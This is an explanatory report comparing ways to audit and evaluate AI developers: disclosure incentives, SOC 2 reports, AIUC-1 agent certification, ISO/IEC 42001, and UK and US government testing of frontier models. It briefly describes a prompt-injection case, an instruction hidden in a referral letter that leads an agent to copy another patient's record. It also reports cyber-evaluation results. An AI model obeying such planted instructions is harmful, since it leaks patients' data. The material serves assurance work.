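The EPA wrote its policy for pollution, so applying it to AI is reasoning by analogy. Suppose a law required AI developers to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before their staff could use it, and a developer's internal auditors discovered that the company had skipped the test for one model.

The developer has little financial reason to disclose this unless somebody else might find out. Inspections could create that risk, and so could employees. If ten people know about the missed test and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one does so is

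1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

With the same costs as in the solvent case, this would be just enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment. But employees who all fear the same executive do not act independently, so the real chance could be much lower. A regulator would be unwise to depend on whistleblowers alone.

The law would also have to define the violation precisely. Internal auditors can establish whether the company ran a required test and, if it didn't, when they learned that. It would be much harder to establish when a model became "insufficiently safe", because the company could sincerely disagree and no clear date would start the 21 days. If the law only required developers to follow their own safety rules, a developer could also write vague rules to avoid having violations to disclose.

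Sixty days may be too long to leave an untested model in use. The regulator could give the developer two days to suspend access and two months to run the test and find out why staff had skipped it. Some failures can't be repaired. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't retrieve the copies other people have downloaded. The EPA's exclusion for serious harm would rule out reduced penalties in some of the worst cases, where a regulator would especially want an early warning. The regulator could instead offer a smaller reduction in those cases and impose a separate penalty for failing to report the violation.

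Voluntary discovery would also need a different definition. If the law made internal audit compulsory for AI developers, the EPA's condition might disqualify everything the auditors found. A private assessor couldn't offer the same bargain because it has no penalties to waive.

Even with a good rule, a regulator couldn't tell whether a developer that disclosed nothing had obeyed the law, missed its violations or hidden them. It would have to inspect some of those developers itself, which would also give the others a reason to disclose.

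## SOC reports: one auditor's report used by many customers

A business that rents software usually can't inspect its supplier the way an environmental regulator can inspect a factory that discloses nothing. AI developers rarely let outsiders check their products, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. Even a willing supplier couldn't easily receive inspectors from 300 customers and their auditors.

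Suppliers usually deal with this through a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The supplier hires an independent accounting firm to examine its controls and gives the firm's report to its customers. The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes these reports as a way for customers to assess the risks of outsourcing. BDO's *ISAE 3402 Audits (SOC 1)* explains that customers' own auditors may also rely on them, which spares the supplier repeated audits of the same controls.

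The saving can be large. Suppose each of the 300 customers would need 40 hours to inspect the supplier, or 12,000 hours in all. If an accounting firm spends 600 hours on one examination and each customer spends 6 hours reading the report, the total is

600 + 300 × 6 = 2,400 hours.

But all 300 customers then depend on the same 600 hours of work, so if the firm misses a fault, they probably all miss it.

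### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect the customers' accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) gives payroll, billing and hosting financial records as examples. If an outside company runs the kitchen equipment wholesaler's payroll, the wholesaler's accounting firm can use that company's SOC 1 report as evidence that the wages in the accounts are right. Outside the United States, auditors often write such reports under ISAE 3402, a standard the IAASB began work on in 2006, partly because companies were outsourcing more.

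A SOC 2 report on a supplier's information systems can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), but many reports cover only some of these. A SOC 3 report uses the same criteria but leaves out the description of the supplier's system. According to the accounting firm KirkpatrickPrice, a supplier can give a SOC 3 report to anyone, whereas SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports are only for customers. A SOC 3 report is useful for advertising but has too little detail for a customer to rely on.

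SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports also come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor examines whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to eighteen months according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. Suppose a supplier's rules say it must close former employees' accounts within a day. The auditor could approve this rule in a Type 1 report as of 1 March even if staff ignored it the next day. For a Type 2 report covering a year, the auditor would pick some people who left during that year and check when the supplier closed their accounts.

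Under ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the auditor cannot reduce testing this year on the grounds that the controls worked last year. A new supplier may be able to offer only a Type 1 report, but that gives a customer little reason to reduce its own checks.

### What a hospital would need to check

Suppose a hospital uses an AI supplier's service to draft discharge letters from patients' records. In May, the supplier sends the hospital a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a favourable opinion, but the hospital still has to read the rest of the report.

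| What to check | What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Security of the letter service only | Look elsewhere for evidence that the letters are accurate |
| Period | The previous calendar year | Confirm that it was using the same version of the service then |
| Exceptions | 2 of 40 former employees kept their access for over a week | Ask which records they could open |
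| Controls the customer must run | The hospital closes its own staff's accounts | Test whether it does |
| Excluded subcontractors | The company that runs the AI model | Ask for that company's report |
| The auditor's standing | A licensed firm that undergoes peer review | Confirm the licence with the state board |
| Time since the period ended | Five months | Ask what has changed |

An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite exceptions. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must investigate the cause of each one and decide whether the control worked well enough overall. If the supplier can't produce the record for an item in the sample, and the auditor has no other suitable way to test it, the item counts as a failure. The hospital may be less tolerant than the auditor. Two failures in a sample of 40 is a failure rate of 5%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere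 from under 1% to about 17%.

The auditor does not test the controls that the supplier expects its customers to run. If a nurse resigns and the hospital forgets to close her account, she can still read patients' letters, even though every control the auditor tested worked. The hospital's internal auditors are well placed to check whether accounts are closed when staff leave.

A supplier can include its subcontractors in the auditor's examination or exclude them. If it excludes them, the auditor looks only at how the supplier monitors them, and that monitoring may consist of reading the subcontractors' own reports. The exclusion matters here because the excluded company runs the AI model and so presumably receives the patients' records.

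The report also gets out of date. The auditor must ask the supplier about important events between the end of the period and the date of the report, but has no duty to do anything after that date. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but this claim is unaudited.

The Journal of Accountancy notes that a SOC report helps the customer assess the risk, but the customer remains responsible for it. The report does not transfer the risk to the accounting firm.

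### Access control and model behaviour

The hospital learns a fair amount about the supplier's access controls that it couldn't easily find out for itself. Depending on which controls the supplier described, the auditor may have tested who can open patients' records, whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in, and whether anyone reviews the access logs.

A hospital can't learn from a SOC report on its supplier's access controls whether the supplier's AI model writes accurate patient letters. If the model leaves a patient's allergy out of 2% of letters and the hospital sends 5,000 letters a month, about 100 patients a month go home with a dangerous omission in their records, even if the access controls work perfectly.

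Adding processing integrity to the report would help a little. The auditor might then confirm that the supplier ran its accuracy test before each new release, but not that the test was a good measure of accuracy on medical letters.

The hospital can measure this itself. Its doctors could compare 300 drafts with the patients' records. If the true rate of omissions were 1%, the chance of finding none would be

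0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

So if the doctors find none, the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, although that could still mean almost 50 patients a month. The result also applies only to the model they tested, so if the supplier changes the model in June, the doctors have to repeat the test.

A government evaluator reading an AI developer's SOC 2 report would have the same difficulty. The report could contain good evidence that few employees can copy the model's weights, but it would contain no evidence about whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

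The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026 that would direct auditors' attention to some of these subjects. According to Umesh, the draft adds points on monitoring models, managing training data, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and prompt manipulation (tricking a model with carefully worded instructions). The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. An auditor could then examine whether the supplier has a sensible way to notice when its letters get worse, but the hospital would still need evidence about the letters themselves.

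### Chains of reliance

The accounting firm that writes the report may rely on the supplier's internal auditors. ISAE 3402 requires the firm to assess those auditors and test the work it uses, much as in a financial audit. But the standard doesn't specifically require the firm to repeat any of the internal auditors' tests, and it doesn't cover direct assistance.

The firm must not mention the internal auditors in its opinion, presumably because readers might think they share responsibility for it. But if the firm used their tests of controls in a Type 2 report, it must describe their work, and how it checked that work, in the report's section on testing. Customers can therefore see which tests the supplier's own employees did. Readers of a company's accounts normally get no such description. A description like this would be just as useful to anyone reading an outside assessment of an AI developer.

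ISAE 3402 applies only to controls that matter for customers' financial reporting, so it doesn't govern the hospital's SOC 2 report. American auditors follow the AICPA's standards and guidance. The AICPA's 2018 guide to SOC 2 also treats some internal audit activities as potentially relevant to the examination, according to a summary by Unified Compliance. The hospital should check the description of the tests to see who performed them, and ask the supplier if this isn't clear. The AICPA is also revising the general standards behind SOC 2 examinations. The drafts would strengthen the provisions on evidence and risk assessment, but the AICPA had not issued a final version by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

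Subcontractors make the chain longer. Suppose an internal auditor at the company that runs the AI model tests who can read the hospital's data. That company's accounting firm checks some of those tests and writes a SOC 2 report. The letter supplier reads the report as part of monitoring its subcontractor, the supplier's own accounting firm confirms that the supplier read it, and the hospital reads the second firm's report. Five organisations are involved, including the hospital, but the internal auditor may be the only person who has looked at most of the access records.

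Information can get lost at each step. The internal auditor may have recorded that engineers can read the data when they repair the system, and the first accounting firm may have put this in a footnote that the supplier didn't notice. If an important finding has an independent 5% chance of getting lost each time it passes from one organisation to the next, the chance that it reaches the hospital after four such steps is

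0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

The hospital can ask for the model company's report and read it directly. If the model company shares the report only with its own customers, the hospital can at least ask the letter supplier which exceptions the report contained.

### Evidence of weak SOC 2 reports

The supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm, and usually wants a favourable report quickly so it can sign up customers. The customers never meet the auditor. Many suppliers also buy software that collects evidence for the examination, and some sellers of this software refer their clients to accounting firms. An April podcast by the Journal of Accountancy (2026) discussed how technology vendors had made SOC reporting more efficient but had also led to promises of "fast and easy" reports.

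The best-known recent allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sells such software. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing. Delve disputes the accusations and says its clients' reports are similar because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

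The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor that offers SOC services. Its notice does not name the vendor or announce any findings. The AICPA says it will act against members who broke professional standards or avoided peer review, and will help refer unlicensed firms to state regulators.

Delve's explanation is possible. Two software companies that use the same cloud host may well have similar controls, and their auditors may describe them in similar words. Identical test results would be more suspicious, as would a description of a control that the software company doesn't have. But a hospital that receives one confidential report has nothing to compare it with, so it could easily miss that the auditor had copied it from another client's report.

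A peer reviewer, an accountant who inspects another firm's work, is better placed to notice. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance on risks in SOC 2 examinations, the Journal of Accountancy reports. According to CertPro, which sells compliance services, the board encourages reviewers to look at several examinations at firms that perform many, and to check whether the firm adapted its tests to each client. The guidance shows that the profession takes the risk seriously, but not how many reports are bad.

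IANS warns that customers who relied on a report that turns out to be worthless could face liability and action by regulators. The hospital would have a better defence if it had checked the auditor's licence and asked about the two exceptions than if it had filed the report unread.

### Adding tests of AI agents

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint offering. (An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, for example by searching a database or sending an email.) *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes the offering as a SOC 2 examination combined with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, with quarterly retesting. Desai runs Schellman, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the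 partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, says it collects the audit evidence while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Sensiba (2026), another firm that audits against the standard, the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of prompts. AIUC has certified agents from companies including the coding company Cursor and the legal software company Harvey, according to KPMG, which also has a certificate.

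These tests cover some of what the hospital couldn't learn from SOC 2. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a patient's referral letter, telling the agent to copy another patient's record into the discharge letter. A SOC 2 auditor might never try this, but AIUC-1 covers such attacks, as well as data leaks and invented facts, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a certified agent. The hospital should still ask whether AIUC tested the agent on medical letters, because an agent could pass tests on subjects like delivery dates and still invent a dose.

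Quarterly retesting also shortens the gap between the test and the customer's decision. If the supplier replaces its model at a random time, the new model will run for about six weeks on average before the next test, and for three months at most. This is much better than a yearly report, although testing each new model before the hospital uses it would be safer.

The certificate covers only the agents that the parties choose at the start to assess, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article by a Schellman employee. A supplier could certify the agent that drafts letters and leave out the one that books operations.

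"Comprehensive" is therefore too strong a word, particularly for a company that develops its own models. AIUC says the standard's section on society covers guardrails against cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Testing whether an agent refuses a dangerous request doesn't show what the underlying model could do if someone stole the weights and removed the guardrails. Certifying an agent also doesn't show whether the developer's executives followed their own safety rules when they released the model. A government evaluator would still have to investigate both.

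AIUC's roles also create an independence problem. It wrote the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors. Sensiba received full accreditation only after AIUC had watched it carry out an audit. According to Sigman, AIUC also looks for gaps before the assessment and helps the company fix them, which creates a self-review threat if AIUC then tests its own advice. Desai argues more generally that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it reviews.

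AIUC's insurance business may make it stricter about certifying agents, since an insurer loses money when an agent it certified causes harm. But this incentive only applies to agents that AIUC also insures, and to harms that the policy covers. An error in a discharge letter, for example, might cost the insurer nothing.

The auditor gives a second opinion on the code and logs, but according to Schellman's description of the process, AIUC runs the adversarial tests. A customer with a lot at stake could ask for AIUC's prompts and results and repeat a sample of the tests. If the hospital reran 50 of the attacks on its own copy of the service, it would learn whether the certified agent behaves the same way with the hospital's settings. It could also add attacks that AIUC hadn't thought of.

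## ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the organisation's own internal audits

AIUC certifies individual agents, but an organisation can also have its overall management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this standard in 2023. It requires organisations to carry out internal audits, so a certification body has to examine them, whereas an accounting firm can choose not to use a client's internal audits.

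### What the certificate covers

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), a national edition identical to the international standard, sets out the requirements for an AI management system. Top managers must adopt an AI policy, staff must assess the risks and the possible effects on people and society, and the organisation must choose controls and check whether they work.

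The organisation decides much of what its management system contains. It sets the system's boundaries and its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The standard lists 38 reference controls, but the organisation can leave some out if it gives reasons in its statement of applicability. Under one control, the organisation defines how it will test its AI systems, but the standard doesn't prescribe the tests or a passing score.

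Suppose the company that drafts discharge letters for the hospital decides it can accept a missing allergy in one letter out of 200. It tests every new model against that figure, keeps the records and rejects any model that fails. The company could well earn the certificate, even if the hospital's doctors think one in 200 is far too many.

### Internal audits and management reviews

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits "at planned intervals" but sets no minimum frequency. The audits must establish whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether it works in practice. The organisation has to define the scope and criteria of each audit, choose auditors who will be objective and impartial, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records.

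"Internal audit" has a wider meaning in ISO/IEC 42001 than in financial audit. It covers any audit the organisation carries out on itself or pays an outsider to carry out on its behalf. The auditor might be a compliance officer from the second line, and the results need not go to the board. A company can therefore satisfy clause 9.2 without an internal audit function in the IIA's sense, so the certificate doesn't show that one exists.

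Under clause 9.3, top managers must review the whole management system at planned intervals. They consider audit results, failures to meet requirements, monitoring data and what happened after the last review, and they record any decisions to change the system. If three audits in a row found that staff released models before the test results arrived, the managers should see the pattern at this review. But some of them may have approved those releases, and the clause doesn't require the board to take part.

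### From application to renewal

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems. Under Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), which has identical text, the applicant first tells the certifier what it wants the certificate to cover, where it operates, which relevant processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped to set up the system. The certifier then plans a cycle that normally lasts three years.

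| Step | When | What the certifier does about internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before the main audit | Checks that the company plans and performs internal audits and management reviews |
| Stage 2 | Before the certificate | Audits both processes along with the rest of the system |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year until the renewal year | Looks at both again, along with complaints, changes and earlier problems |
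| Recertification | Third year | Audits the whole system again and reviews its performance over the cycle |

Stage 1 is a readiness check. The certifier reads the company's documents, talks to its staff and may postpone stage 2 if the company isn't ready. The certification body Brand Compliance tells its clients to complete the internal audit and management review before stage 1.

In stage 2, the certifier visits the company, interviews people, watches them work and examines records. It reports any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity, which is "major" if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it has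 to repeat stage 2. The people who carried out the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate.

### Extra rules for certifying AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces these requirements in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

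A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments", because it would be judging its own work. It may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. These rules don't apply to AIUC's standard, but AIUC's practice of helping companies fix gaps before it assesses them would be hard to reconcile with them.

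These rules don't remove the certifier's financial interest in keeping a client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. They must also have audited other management systems under supervision. As a group, the audit team must understand machine learning and be able to assess risks and impacts and to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

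Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without this information, it must tell the company that the audit can't take place until they agree on access. This gives the certifier a clear reason to refuse a superficial audit, though the certifier also decides what counts as adequate.

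### Whether internal audit can reduce the certifier's own sampling

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has no counterpart to the rules in ISA 610 that let an accounting firm replace some of its own tests with those of internal auditors. One of its principles is that certification decisions should rest on evidence "obtained by the certification body". The principles are not binding, but the standard also requires the certifier to collect information through "appropriate sampling" and verify it.

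The standard sets no sample sizes, however, and it has certifiers consider previous audit results and the management system's demonstrated effectiveness when they plan their work. Good internal audits could be part of the evidence for that effectiveness. But for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from reducing the total audit time once it has calculated it, though the certifier can divide that time among its auditors.

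A certifier can't accept an internal audit in place of its own evidence or use one to shorten the calculated audit time, but it can use the internal audit to decide where to look. Suppose it has 40 hours at the letter company and plans to spend 8 on data quality and 8 on releases of new models. If the internal auditors tested the data records thoroughly but never looked at releases, the certifier might instead spend 4 hours on data and 12 on releases. The total is still 40 hours, but the certifier examines less of the data because the internal auditors have covered it, which is what financial auditors mean by reliance. The certifier must still gather some evidence of its own on data quality, but the standards don't specify how much.

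Certifiers of other management systems once had explicit permission to rely on internal audit. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) is the worldwide association of bodies that accredit certifiers. Its *Advanced Surveillance and Recertification Procedures* (2008) allowed certifiers to place "greater (but not total) reliance" on the internal audits and management reviews of clients whose quality or environmental systems had proved effective over time. The IAF withdrew these rules on 31 October 2019, according to *Withdrawal of IAF MD 3* (2020), a notice from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, and certifiers had a year to move their clients to the ordinary procedures. The IAF (2019) resolution gives no reason.

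The IAF described a narrower exception in an answer to certifiers that quotes its 2011 guidance. If the risk of continuing a certification was low, a certifier could check documents such as internal audit results off site instead of visiting, but only for a short time. The IAF ceased operations in January 2026 and now refers people to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

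One reason to treat certifiers differently from financial auditors is that internal audit is part of the management system being certified. If a certifier accepted the internal auditors' conclusion that the system works, it would be using one part of the system as proof that the whole system works. This argument isn't conclusive, because American auditors may use internal auditors' tests, with the usual checks, when they give an opinion on a company's financial controls.

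A certifier's reliance on internal audits is also harder for anyone else to see than an accounting firm's. An accounting firm has to document which internal audit work it used and why. A certifier's report must summarise the evidence on the internal audit process, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't specifically require the certifier to record where it sampled less because of an internal audit. The report goes to the client, and outsiders usually see only the certificate.

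### An internal audit report with no findings

Suppose the letter company changed its models or their instructions 60 times last year. Its rules require an accuracy test before each release. Its internal auditor examined 10 releases and reported no findings.

The report may be accurate. Clause 9.2 doesn't require an audit to find anything, and a certifier that penalised clean reports would encourage internal auditors to pad them with trivial complaints. But a new management system usually has some faults. Suppose half of all first internal audits are careless, and that careless audits find nothing 80% of the time while careful ones find nothing 10% of the time. Then

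0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89,

so about 89% of the clean reports come from careless audits. A competent certifier would therefore begin by finding out who did the audit and how.

The certifier asks for the audit plan, the auditor's notes and the list of ten releases. It learns that the auditor works in the team that approves releases, which raises doubts about objectivity. The sample was also small. If 6 of the 60 releases had skipped the test, the probability that ten releases chosen at random would include none of them is

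(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.32, or 32%.

The certifier then compares the clean report with other records. The complaints file contains a letter from a hospital about a missing allergy in June, and the company's engineers had traced the error to an untested release that wasn't among the auditor's ten. The certifier samples 12 other releases, including several from June, and finds two more without a test. It also rechecks the auditor's ten and finds that one was tested two days after its release. The auditor had confirmed that a test record existed but hadn't checked the date.

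The certifier reports one nonconformity for the untested releases and another for an internal audit that wasn't impartial. It could classify the first as major if the untested releases cast significant doubt on whether the company controls its releases effectively. The certifier describes the evidence in detail but doesn't suggest the cause or the solution, because the company has to work those out itself. At the next surveillance visit, the certifier checks whether the company has chosen a more independent auditor and what that auditor found.

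A company with weak internal audits doesn't meet the standard, so a certifier can't disregard them as an accounting firm could. Certification therefore puts more direct pressure on a company to improve its internal audits than a financial audit does.

### What an AI developer's certificate tells an outsider

Gomez and colleagues report that developers of advanced AI typically disclose their security certificates, including ISO ones, on web pages called trust centres, citing those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer described as "ISO-certified" may not have a certified AI management system, since other ISO standards cover subjects such as information security. A reader has to look for the number 42001 and check the certificate's scope, sites, expiry date and issuer.

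The certificate's scope matters most, because a developer could seek certification for the chatbot it sells to businesses and leave out the research division that trains its next model. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this somewhat by requiring the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so an outside evaluator can ask the developer for that document and see which controls the developer left out.

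Critics can fairly object that even a broad certificate reveals little about dangerous capabilities. Suppose two developers' models could both help someone attack a power grid. One developer considers the risk unacceptable and delays release, while the other considers it small and releases its model. Both could be certified if each assessed the possible harm to society and followed its own procedures. The certifier must check the risk assessment, but an auditor with one year of AI experience may be unable to tell whether the developer's tests would have revealed the capability. The certifier could bring in a technical expert, who would have to work alongside an auditor. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products.

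The best reply comes from Gomez and colleagues, who argue that model tests give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but that this evidence quickly goes out of date as models and methods of attack change. Audits of security systems and of how a company makes decisions stay valid for longer and cover risks that model tests miss, such as theft of the weights. They make this argument about internal audits, but it applies to certification too. In stage 2, the certifier must confirm that the developer follows its own policies and procedures. If the management system includes the developer's safety framework, the certifier could discover that executives released a model before the required tests were complete.

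The certifier might discover this late, however. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release about three between yearly visits, and the certifier may not examine all of them. A government evaluator would learn more from the certifier's report than from the certificate, because the report should describe the evidence on internal audits and any nonconformities. The certifier must keep the report confidential, so the evaluator would need the developer's consent to read it, unless a law or contract gave it access.

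## Government AI institutes and developer-run evaluations

A certifier examines how a developer manages AI, but a government may also want to know what a particular model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a power company's network. The developer has usually tested for this already, so a government evaluator has to decide how far to trust a test that the company ran on its own product.

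### Three ways to treat a developer's test

Suppose a developer builds a simulated company network and tells its new model to break in. The model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the developer concludes that the risk is low enough to release the model.

A government evaluator can run its own tests, perhaps on a network it designed. The result then doesn't depend on the developer's honesty or skill, but the evaluator needs access to the model, people who can design a good test, and time.

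The evaluator can instead review the developer's test and reasoning. It reads how the developer built the network and which tools the model had, and asks why a 10% success rate is acceptable. This could expose a bad argument, but the evaluator can't tell from a written summary whether the model failed 90 times.

Alternatively, the evaluator can rerun some of the attempts from the developer's test and, if the results agree, use that test in place of one it would otherwise have run. Only this use of the developer's work counts as reliance in the sense of ISA 610.

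Government institutes mostly run their own tests and do some reviewing. They have no established procedure for reliance comparable to those in financial audit, but there is demand for one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three functions of outside assessors: "confirming the soundness of developer-led evaluations", applying independent methods, and adding to the developer's own capacity (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

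### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a British government department. It has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes the institute's main methods. The institute runs automated sets of questions and tasks, some of which require the model to find a hidden piece of text in a target computer. It also uses red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Finally, it compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

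The institute arranges this work in three tiers, and a worrying result in one tier leads to the next.

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Efforts by hand to get the model's best performance, some red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full red teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

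The institute calls the tiers an ideal it is working towards, and it doesn't always get enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That may be too short even for a light round with proper quality checks. The institute also considered the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a model as safe.

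Two of its 2026 evaluations can be compared with the developer's claims. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and considered the model so dangerous that the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model had improved a lot, but they don't show whether it could take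 over a well-defended company's network, because the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. A review of Anthropic's own results would have done little to persuade people who doubted the company.

The second case concerns OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated network called Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately planted any route for an attacker. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

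OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI was describing the released product, while the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the model could do and warned that its results don't reflect public use. Neither account shows how often a determined attacker could get past the released version's safeguards. Measuring that would require another test.

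### The American centre and the June 2026 executive order

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

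CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

All of this is voluntary. Transformer points out that CAISI's duties are not written into law and that no developer or other agency has to act on its findings. The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) would establish a centre for AI evaluation by statute.

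President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created another voluntary route. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model would not count as covered on the grounds that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

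Outsiders can't tell which of the three approaches the government takes to a developer's tests. The administration finalised its testing framework by early August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. Transformer reports that in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The centre has continued some public work. For example, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance it helped write on AI incidents during training and testing.

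The US centre's independence is also in doubt. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official said the plan to move three senior officials was due to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Another country's institute that wanted to use the centre's results would now have to ask whether the White House, as well as the developer, could influence them.

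In February 2025, Scale AI, a private company, announced a plan that would have made such sharing routine. Scale would develop tests with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could have Scale test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with a global network of government institutes. Each government would then not have needed to build its own testing facilities, much as a supplier with one SOC report avoids hundreds of inspections. But because sharing was optional, developers could have withheld bad results.

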